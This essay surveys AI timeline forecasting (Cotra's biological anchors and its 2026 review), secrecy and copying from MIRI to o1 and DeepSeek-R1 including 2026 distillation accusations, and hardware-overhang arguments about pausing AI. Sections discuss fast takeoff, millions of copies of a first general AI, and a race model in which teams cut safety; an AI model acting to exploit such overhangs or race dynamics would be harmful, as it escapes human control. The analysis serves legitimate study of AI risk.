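In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, accepted most of the weaknesses that people had pointed out to him. He valued the method for setting rough limits on when AI will arrive. He argued that if the world can afford to build AI by one very wasteful route, then by that time somebody will probably have built it by that route or a cheaper one.

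Karnofsky's answer to Yudkowsky, *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), quotes Cotra saying that her dates could well be too late, for the same reason Yudkowsky gave. She then adjusted them later, because a company might have enough computing power and still lack the data or the testing, and treated the figures as a rough central estimate. Karnofsky's median was later still, around 2060.

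He replied to the point about the 20 watts that computation has proved to be a useful measure. AI systems improve steadily as they use more of it, and they had begun to see and to recognise speech as their use of it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He would have forecast from wattage if it had followed the same pattern and nobody had a better measure. This seems to me the strongest reply available, because it replaces an analogy with a pattern that one can check.

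Karnofsky was less convincing about Moravec's 1988 forecast. He called it impressive because most people at the time would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight, but by that standard almost any date in the following century would look good.

The exchange also produced some evidence on whether hardware or ideas had contributed more to progress. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra, looked at the program that won the 1995 computer chess championship. With modern software, a team could have won using about 50 times less compute. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. So hardware seems to have mattered more. But software matters far more for reaching the strength of a 2015 program, because the old programs stop improving with extra compute long before they get there. Another commenter, Mark Xu, suggested that each method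 has a range in which extra compute helps, and that a new method mostly extends the range. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM fits this quite well.

### The 2026 review and a rebuttal

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then the report's forecast of 2052 looked too late to most people he took seriously, and he wanted to know which input was responsible. He relied on John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's data with Cotra's assumptions and those of a 2023 update by Tom Davidson.

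Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices turned out fairly close. This was a considerable success, since a billion-dollar training run sounded ridiculous in 2020. Her largest error was on algorithmic progress, which she had assumed would be about 30% a year. Epoch's figure was 200%, a threefold gain. She had also not accounted for companies running their chips for longer on each model, which made a smaller difference. Overall, the effective compute behind the best models grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with her forecast of 3.6-fold.

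The anchors at 10³³ are roughly ten powers of ten above GPT-3. A gap of that size takes about 18 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and just under 10 years at 10.7-fold. Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got a date of 2030, compared with Davidson's 2043.

Alexander thinks Cotra went wrong by relying on image recognition, where researchers had already found the easy improvements. Later measurements suggest another reason. Much of the threefold gain comes from methods that help more in larger training runs, and Byrnes puts the rest of the progress in learning algorithms at up to 30% a year, the same as Cotra's figure. She may have been roughly right about new ideas but wrong to treat their value as independent of scale. She still needed the threefold figure to forecast when AI would arrive, because her model assumed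 that training runs would keep growing.

The blogger Nostalgebraist had already pointed out that a complicated model could depend on one or two shaky numbers, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who studies AI risks, objected that Cotra had entered the rate of algorithmic progress as a single fixed value, which made her range of dates too narrow.

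A rebuttal to Alexander's review appeared soon afterwards, complaining mainly that he had let the method off too lightly. Rough estimates work when each input is off by a factor of perhaps two, because errors in different directions partly cancel. Multiplying five such inputs typically gives an answer that is off by a factor of about five. The method fails when an input could be wrong by any amount, and on this view the compute needed for general AI is such an input. Averaging six guesses hides the problem. The rebuttal argued that the nematodes should have been a warning, because the computation done by worms has no bearing on how hard it is to design a mind. Alexander had already argued that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the date. That defends the arithmetic, but it gives a critic who distrusts all the anchors no reason to trust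 the middle one.

The rebuttal also disputed Alexander's claim that no paradigm shift had occurred. GPT-5, released in 2025, probably took only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken very roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the improvement came from long reasoning, which uses compute when the model runs rather than during training. Alexander had noticed this change but thought it too small to count as a paradigm shift. One commenter defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't keep adding gains the way larger training runs did.

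### Comparing the two camps

Cotra and Karnofsky were clearly right that scale would work for longer than most people expected. Yudkowsky guessed that the GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the usual way, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at about the level of a GPT-4. Models have since gone well past GPT-4. He could fairly point out that they used a great deal of reinforcement learning and better data, so this was not a case of scaling "the exact GPT architecture". Still, someone who admired his essay in 2021 would have been surprised by how much models improved.

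Yudkowsky's forecast of the date looks better than Cotra's so far. He expected AI before 2050, and opinion has moved toward his view. His reasons have held up less well, because he thought a new paradigm would probably bring the date forward, and most progress so far has come from the existing one. He also hasn't committed to a single date in public. He offered the economist Bryan Caplan an even-odds bet, not entirely seriously, that the world would end by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that AI might take surprisingly long from there. General AI has not arrived, so Cotra's forecast of 2052 could still be right. She gave only a 10% chance by 2031, however, so her forecast will look poor if AI comes before then.

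Neither side described the systems of 2026 in much detail. Cotra's calculation was for one very large network, although she thought a collection of many AI systems might well be the more likely route. She foresaw that the length of the tasks a model can handle would matter, and researchers now measure it. Yudkowsky expected AI to be built with a method that nobody knew how to use in 2021, unless it came as early as 2025. He mentioned mixture-of-experts designs, which are now common in large models, but only as an example of what might save compute, and he said he did not expect them to succeed.

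The two sides differed most clearly in how they stated their forecasts. Cotra published her probabilities along with a spreadsheet, so Crox could find the faulty number and replace it. Yudkowsky thought that putting figures on his intuitions would make them worse. That may be true of him, but without figures, "well before 2050" is compatible with almost anything in the next twenty years. His supporters reply that a vague forecast in the right direction is better than a precise one that misleads a large foundation. That is a fair point for someone deciding how to spend money in 2020, but later forecasters could learn where the error was only from the precise forecast.

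### Forecasts in 2026

People still make compute-based forecasts, though the 2052 date is out of favour. In his review, Alexander put current opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect today's methods to stall. The 2030 result assumes that effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year. Epoch AI's own estimates of how long data centres and power plants take to build suggest that growth may be slower. A slowdown in spending would also slow any algorithmic progress that depends on larger runs.

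Other forecasters instead extrapolate from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The AI Futures team guessed that AI would begin to seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take a person between a few weeks and a few months. The team's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, estimates that this length doubles every four to four and a half months. Going from tasks that take a working day to tasks that take a working month would require between four and five doublings, or about a year and a half at that rate.

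This avoids having to guess how much compute a mind needs, but as with Moravec's forecast, somebody still has to choose which level on the curve counts as general AI. Alexander also warns that a task length measured on a test may not match the same length of real work.

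## Secrecy and copying: from MIRI's closed research to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Forecasts based on computing power usually assume that any developer with enough money can use the best current methods. People who expected general AI to come from a key insight had reason to doubt this, because whoever found the insight could keep it secret. Yudkowsky told Hanson that keeping a project secret for two years was not unheard of, and in 2018 his institute, MIRI, stopped publishing most of its research.

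### MIRI's closed research

MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting new lines of research alongside its older mathematical work. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), described a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy for this research. Results would stay inside the institute unless staff decided to release a particular one, usually because they expected it to make AI safer.

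MIRI's new research looked for an alternative to gradient descent that would produce systems people could understand. Soares did not claim that MIRI knew how to build general AI, and he expected most outsiders to find the research of no practical interest. But he worried that nobody can tell in advance where a deep idea will lead. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that a programmer knows how large the rounding error can be. It makes no calculation faster, so its inventors could safely tell everyone. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. If MIRI's ideas turned out to be like probability theory, publishing them might speed up the development of the systems it feared.

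He also gave more ordinary reasons: MIRI's researchers had been shying away from ideas whose dangers they had not yet considered, they reported thinking more freely in private, and writing for outsiders took time. He expected substantial drawbacks, since secrecy would make it harder for the institute to recruit, raise money and get criticism from other scientists. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in the Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment was useful because others could learn from its consequences.

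Soares recognised that the argument for secrecy was weaker if deep learning was already close to general AI, because MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence it. He thought this was plausible but would not rely on it. He also accepted that people could reach general AI by brute optimisation, without understanding it, as evolution had produced general intelligence.

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported that the new research had largely failed. It later moved towards policy and public outreach (MIRI, 2024). MIRI does not seem to have found a decisive insight, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a group can keep one secret.

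### Bostrom on openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran an Oxford institute that studied long-term risks, observed that the leading AI companies were fairly open at the time. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences and sometimes released their code. One reason was that talented researchers wanted to build a reputation, so a secretive employer would have had trouble hiring them.

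Bostrom held a careful version of the early expectation about secret projects. He reasoned that if everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. More groups can then build systems close to the best, and the leader finds it harder to stop and work on safety. If developers keep their methods secret, one of them might make a breakthrough that the others lack. He thought a single company or small group was more likely to get far ahead this way than by controlling most of the world's computing power.

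But secrecy does not necessarily help small groups, as a simple model in one of Bostrom's footnotes shows. Suppose each researcher finds a given idea at a rate of 0.02 a year (a made-up figure). Over ten years, a lone researcher has a chance of 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, of finding it, and a group of ten has a chance of 1 − e^(−2), or 86%. If only one idea is missing, the group is 4.8 times as likely to succeed. If five are missing and nobody publishes, the lone researcher and the group must each find all five, and the group is about 2,500 times as likely to succeed. A small team therefore does best when everyone else publishes and it has to find only the last idea.

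### A model of racing teams

Projects can keep their progress secret as well as their methods. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied secrecy about progress in *Racing to the Precipice*, using a model in which *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity *e*. At 0 they do not care who wins, and at 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

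Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same *s*. Each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. Against this, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

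s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity between them. It rises with μ, because cutting corners does not help much when teams differ widely in skill.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

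| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous here because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has a reason to hurry. But in some cases, such as when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

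In a race that depends on computing power, rivals can judge one another from chip purchases and test scores, so the last row of the table is probably the closest to reality. Published methods also increase the number of teams. But the model has a single race with one winner, whereas companies release new systems every few months and copy each other's. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of these effects than to their size.

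### How OpenAI became less open

For most of the 2010s, deep learning research worked much as Bostrom described. Google published the transformer with its code, and OpenAI based its GPT models on it. When OpenAI was founded in December 2015, it promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of the founders, as saying that giving AI to as many people as possible was the best defence against its misuse.

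The company qualified this promise within three years. In its 2018 charter, it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, as Axios noted in a report on MIRI. In February 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2 but released only a small version of the model, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already used the paper and about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train a copy of the same size, which they published in August, about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2.

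OpenAI published the method behind GPT-3 but sold access to the model instead of releasing its weights. It withheld even the size of GPT-4. Sutskever told The Verge in March 2023 that the company had been wrong to share so much in its early years. He said competition was the main reason for the change at that point, and safety would become more important later. Google and Anthropic nevertheless had models with test scores similar to GPT-4's within about a year.

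### What o1 revealed

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely used reasoning model. The model was much better at mathematics than earlier ones, and OpenAI had developed the method privately, so the release was the best test so far of whether a company could keep an insight secret. Reuters had reported on an internal OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, explained that reinforcement learning had taught o1 to work through a long chain of thought before answering. The model's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous main model, solved 12%.

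OpenAI did not disclose how large o1 was, which problems it had trained on, how training scored its attempts or how much compute this took. It also hid the chain of thought and showed users only a summary. Its reasons included competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning.

Outside researchers disagreed about how o1 worked. Some thought it must search through many possible next steps, as a chess program does. Others thought a second network must grade each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by the hedge fund High-Flyer, tried both and reported that neither had worked well. It had a simpler method, part of which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 was released. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published a related way of training on problems with checkable answers in November 2024.

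In November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI previewed o1, DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after the o1 preview, it published the weights of the finished model, R1, and a paper on how to train such a model.

### DeepSeek's recipe

DeepSeek began with V3, a mixture-of-experts language model it had trained on ordinary text. V3 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. In a first experiment, called R1-Zero, the company gave V3 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and told it to write out its reasoning before the answer. A simple program checked the result, either by comparing it with the known answer or by running the code. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using the required layout, and no person or second network judged its reasoning.

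The learning rule, called group relative policy optimisation, has the model answer the same problem several times and compares each attempt with the others. An attempt with reward *r* gets the score

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation

and training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times, with a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing.

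During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 16% to 71%. It also began writing longer answers and going back to check its own steps, although DeepSeek had not shown it examples of this. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. DeepSeek trained the final model, R1, in four steps to correct these faults:

1. It fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand readable, worked-out solutions.
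2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model solve many problems, kept about 600,000 good solutions, added about 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned V3 on the whole set.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, in which other networks also scored answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

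R1 solved 79.8% of the AIME problems, while the December version of o1 solved 79.2%. A month before R1's release, OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, with a score of 96.7%.

Other groups quickly confirmed that the basic method worked. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced it on a simple number game for less than $30. But when DeepSeek ran its reinforcement learning on a smaller model, with 32 billion weights, the resulting model solved 47% of the AIME problems, far fewer than R1. So the missing insight could be described in a few pages, but building a leading reasoning model with it also required a large, well-trained model to start from.

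### DeepSeek's chips and costs

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export rules, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Newspapers around the world repeated the $5.6 million figure in January 2025. In a version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek added that the reasoning stage had cost $294,000 on 512 chips.

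By the counting rule used for GPT-3, V3 took about

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

which is about ten times the compute for GPT-3 and a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. The training run was cheap for its quality, but not small.

The $5.6 million covers only V3's official training run. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent well over $500 million on hardware. DeepSeek has not confirmed this. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly as cheap as one would expect by then, since Anthropic had trained a better model the year before for a few tens of millions of dollars.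 He had an interest in making his competitor look ordinary, but most measurements of algorithmic progress also imply that the cost of matching older models falls over time.

Amodei also said DeepSeek had caught up so fast because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new. Every company was still spending little on it, and small investments brought large gains. For a while, then, any group with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. He expected this to end once the leading companies put hundreds of millions of dollars into this kind of training.

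### How methods spread

Papers were the main way ideas spread until about 2022, and they still matter. A paper makes an idea available to everyone at once, but readers must supply the hardware and work out whatever the paper leaves out.

People take ideas with them when they change jobs, including practical knowledge that papers leave out. Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who are listed first on the papers on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers who had worked on its reasoning models. An employer can forbid staff from taking documents, but California, where most of these companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor.

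Distillation requires only the teacher model's answers to a large number of questions, not its weights or its makers' cooperation. DeepSeek did this openly with its own system, using 800,000 examples from R1 to train six smaller models that other companies had published. The one with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the AIME problems, compared with 47% for a model of that size trained with reinforcement learning alone. Distillation also took less computing power.

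Releasing a model's weights gives others a finished system. R1's licence allows anyone to run the model, adapt it or distil from it. Running it takes a lot of memory, since at one byte per weight the model fills 671 gigabytes, more than eight chips with 80 gigabytes each can hold. Users also cannot tell from the weights what text the model was trained on.

Model weights can also be leaked or stolen. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal discussions the year before and read about the company's technology, but had not reached the systems that hold its models. Nobody has publicly shown that a rival stole the weights of a leading closed model, although a rival that did so would have little reason to disclose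 it.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek and others were trying to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). That month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, which it does not offer in China. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a normal method that companies routinely use on their own models, but said that doing so covertly with a competitor's model broke its terms of service.

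American security agencies added their own accusations on 8 September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies said that DeepSeek had used it to train V3 and R1, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Two days later Anthropic published a longer report that named seven companies and dated most of the activity to the summer of 2026.

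| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | not named | 3.4 million, June to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | named again |

The September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), which also lists Xiaomi and SenseTime. If each exchange yielded one usable example, Alibaba would have collected nearly 190 times as many examples as DeepSeek used to make its small models from R1. DeepSeek's February total would have been less than a fifth of the number it used for those models.

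China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the agencies' claims the next day as baseless. A spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of a double standard because American developers had distilled Chinese models (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba in June had drawn a similar response. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng as saying that Anthropic was trying to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic named three months later.

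Each side has something to gain. Anthropic sells a competing product and, as Semafor notes, has consistently supported export restrictions on China. The ministry speaks for the country whose companies are accused. Only Anthropic can see the account records behind its figures. The ministry's reply mostly doesn't address the narrower complaint about false accounts, since using a common technique can still breach a contract.

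It is harder to say whether distillation explains DeepSeek's success. Just Security, a website on law and national security, concludes that China's gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. DeepSeek said in the peer-review exchange over its *Nature* paper that it had not deliberately distilled OpenAI's models, although the web text it used for V3 contained pages that those models had written. Distillation could have improved V3 considerably, but it is a poor explanation for R1-Zero's progress, because that experiment used only problems and checked answers, and o1's reasoning was hidden. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that nobody has published a measurement of distillation's effect on the Chinese industry as a whole. Counts of exchanges do not show how much those exchanges improved a model.

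### How far open-weight models lag

In late 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. A related estimate in January 2026 put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The three-month and seven-month figures cover different groups, so they do not show that the gap had grown. Meta's models count towards the three-month figure but not the seven-month one, which includes Chinese models whether or not their weights are public, although most of the leading ones have public weights.

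The real delays are probably somewhat longer than these. Developers who are catching up can tune their models to well-known tests. The delays are also counted from a model's release, and closed companies often use a new model internally for months before that.

Even so, the delay is short compared with the time careful developers might want. To explain why tight competition is dangerous, Bostrom imagined a safety measure that takes six months to design and test once the AI is otherwise ready. A company with a lead of three to seven months could lose all or most of it by stopping to do this work.

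### What is secret now

The leading companies still do not publish the weights of their best models, and they say little about their training data. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data or the code that trained it, so within days the company Hugging Face started a project, Open R1, to reconstruct them. In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but it also kept their training data private. Companies also keep smaller discoveries secret, such as which settings keep a large run stable or which practice problems teach the most. Competitors can eventually work these out, but each experiment takes time and chips.

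Any competent group knows the general method, which is to train a large transformer on text, improve the data, and then apply reinforcement learning to problems with checkable answers. It also knows that this works, which was perhaps the most useful thing OpenAI revealed in September 2024. Before then, a company that spent heavily on reinforcement learning for reasoning risked wasting its money. OpenAI removed much of that risk for others by publishing charts that showed accuracy rising with compute, though it did not explain how to reproduce the result.

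The public record is biased because it leaves out insights that groups have kept secret. OpenAI seems to have worked on its reasoning method for about a year before outsiders could use the result, and some company may hold a better one today. But o1 became easy to imitate after OpenAI started selling it, and a company that has to pay for large data centres can't delay selling for long. A small group that needed only a few computers could have waited longer.

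## The hardware overhang argument and proposals to pause AI

When a new method spreads as quickly as o1's did, what happens next depends partly on how much hardware is ready to use it. Sandberg and Shulman called this ready hardware a hardware overhang. People now often cite it as an argument against pausing AI, but they use the term for several claims. Some mean that the world's computers could run a vast number of copies of the first general AI as soon as it exists. Others mean that chips would accumulate during a ban on large training runs, so AI would advance suddenly when the ban ended. A few add that ideas for better algorithms would accumulate too. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the one about copies can be true whether or not anyone pauses.

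### Many copies of the first general AI

The claim about copies is the oldest. Sandberg and Shulman argued for it by considering the case where the software arrives long after the hardware that can run it. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, still uses the claim to define the term in its entry *Hardware overhang* (2018).

They concluded that a general AI that came late would arrive suddenly, while one that came early would at first grow only as fast as hardware did. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg doubted that anyone could coherently argue for a late but smooth arrival. He thought a sudden arrival would be more dangerous, because societies would be unprepared and the leading project would have strong reasons to skimp on safety. The argument therefore included, from the start, the idea that faster progress might be safer. Sandberg wrote that if AI looked likely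 to come late, people might try to remove the software obstacles early or speed up brain emulation instead.

Others soon repeated the argument. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with an internet of other computers to take over (quoted in dw2blog, 2011). In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both at Yudkowsky's institute, wrote of a "computing overhang" and warned that copies of an AI could quickly outnumber people.

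Bostrom made the overhang part of a general theory of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, summarises his model as

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while the difficulty halves, the system improves four times as fast. Bostrom thought hardware could keep the difficulty low, since a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more computers. An AI that had learned to read could also absorb the internet quickly. He concluded that going from human level to far beyond it would more likely take minutes to years than decades.

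One participant in the reading group objected that builders would already have used these resources before their AI reached human level. They would buy extra hardware if it was cheap and helpful, and the AI would read most of the internet in the course of learning to read. Events have supported the point about text, since language models had read much of the internet long before they could do most intellectual work. The point about hardware is partly right, because companies use as many chips as they can get for their best models, so twenty years' worth of idle machines has not built up. But they need most of those chips for training, and the chips become available for other uses when training ends.

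A realistic case shows how many copies this allows. Take a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than the estimate for Grok 3, spread over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The chips must deliver

5 × 10²⁶ / 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

If one copy of the finished model needs 10¹³ FLOP per second, the same chips could run about six million copies, comparable to the number of full-time researchers in the world. The 10¹³ figure is an assumption. A model like DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion weights for each token and two FLOP for each weight, would need about that much to write 135 tokens a second. 10¹³ is also the low end of Carlsmith's range for the human brain. With Cotra's estimate of 10¹⁶, the chips could run only about 6,000 copies, as many as a fairly large company has employees.

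Both figures are probably too high for text generation, because a chip that writes one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for memory. Even so, training a model takes far more computation than running it, and the gap widens as models grow. By the Chinchilla rule, a model three times larger needs three times as much text, so it takes nine times as much computation to train but only three times as much to run. A reader of an AI Impacts post illustrated the gap with GPT-4, guessing that it took about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run. If it was trained on 25,000 chips, Epoch AI's figure, OpenAI could have used them to run some 3,000 copies, each serving many users at once.

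The argument about copies therefore still holds after the change from insight to computing power, but for a different reason. Sandberg and Shulman's version depended on hardware improving during a long wait for the right idea, whereas the overhang now comes from the training run itself.

### Altman's essay and the 2023 letter

Sam Altman used the argument as a reason to go faster. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, he compared futures in which general AI came soon or late and the takeoff was slow or fast. He thought soon and slow was the safest combination. An early arrival would leave less of a compute overhang. If the best AI systems always need a large share of the world's hardware, no single discovery can suddenly produce thousands of them. A slower takeoff would give people more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

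A month later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter asking every AI lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable by outsiders, and wanted governments to impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. No leading lab stopped. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, but said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time.

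Altman had compared AI arriving early with AI arriving late. After the letter, opponents of a pause instead compared steady progress with a halt followed by a sudden jump. They pointed out that Nvidia would keep designing and selling chips during the pause, so a company could train a far larger model than before as soon as the pause ended.

### A three-year pause

One of the largest estimates of this leap appears in the comments under *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post written in August 2023 and published later. The commenter imagined a three-year pause in which Nvidia released three new generations of graphics card, each four times better than the last, so that a billion dollars would buy 64 times as much computing power. He multiplied that by another 64 for better algorithms and by 8 for companies doubling their spending every year. The first training run after the pause would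 then be about 32,000 times larger in effect than the last one before it.

Measured trends give a much smaller number. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips grows by about 30% a year, or a factor of 2.2 over three years. Nvidia would have to release new generations far faster than it does to reach the commenter's 64, since the 4090 came out in 2022 and the 5090 in early 2025. Algorithmic progress over the same three years would contribute another factor of 2.2 at Byrnes's rate of 30% a year, or 27 at Epoch's rate of threefold a year.

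| Growth over three years | Commenter's guess | Measured trends |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 64 | 2.2 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 2.2 to 27 |
| Spending (assumed to double yearly) | 8 | 8 |
| Combined | about 32,000 | about 40 to 475 |

The supply of chips might hold the growth back further. Epoch estimates that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips grew about 2.3-fold a year, or 12-fold over three years. Eight times the spending at 2.2 times the FLOP per dollar would buy about 18 times as many FLOP, so the company would have to use a larger share of the world's chips than before. Steve Newman's *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives a much higher growth rate for AI computing capacity, roughly sevenfold a year, or a thousandfold since the start of 2022. Part of that growth came from factories switching from other chips to AI chips, which they can't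 do over and over.

AI would also have advanced without a pause. According to the comparison Alexander used in his review of Cotra's forecast, the effective compute behind the best models has grown about 10.7-fold a year, or roughly 1,200-fold over three years. Measured in powers of ten, a 40- to 475-fold leap would recover between half and nine-tenths of the lost progress. That would still be a large jump, since training compute grew about 60-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

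These calculations assume that chips, software and budgets would grow as much during a pause as without one. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* disputes this, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for AI chips, so manufacturers would invest less in designing and producing them. Fewer people would enter the field, and companies would spend less on the software and expertise that large runs require. The author would expect a spike if a pause held back only one of these inputs, but argues that it would hold back nearly all of them.

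Commenters replied that Nvidia also sells to gamers, that people would keep using existing models, and that nobody would leave the field over a pause of a few years. These objections have some force against a cap on the largest training runs. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, with about $2 billion going to running models for users and most of the rest to experiments. A company could still do much of this under a cap. The author's reply was stronger for a longer pause, since no company would keep increasing its budget for ten years if it could not train a better model.

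### Whether progress would catch up

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a cap on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if companies suddenly escape it, by evasion or repeal, and can then make up most of the progress they missed. While the cap stays in place, how quickly they could catch up without it is irrelevant.

The amount of ground a company loses by pausing lies somewhere between the predictions of two simple models. In one, AI progress follows an underlying curve, and a company that restarts jumps back to it. In the other, a company that stops for three years restarts where it left off and stays three years behind. Whether a leading lab that pauses alone loses its lead also depends on how much ground it can recover.

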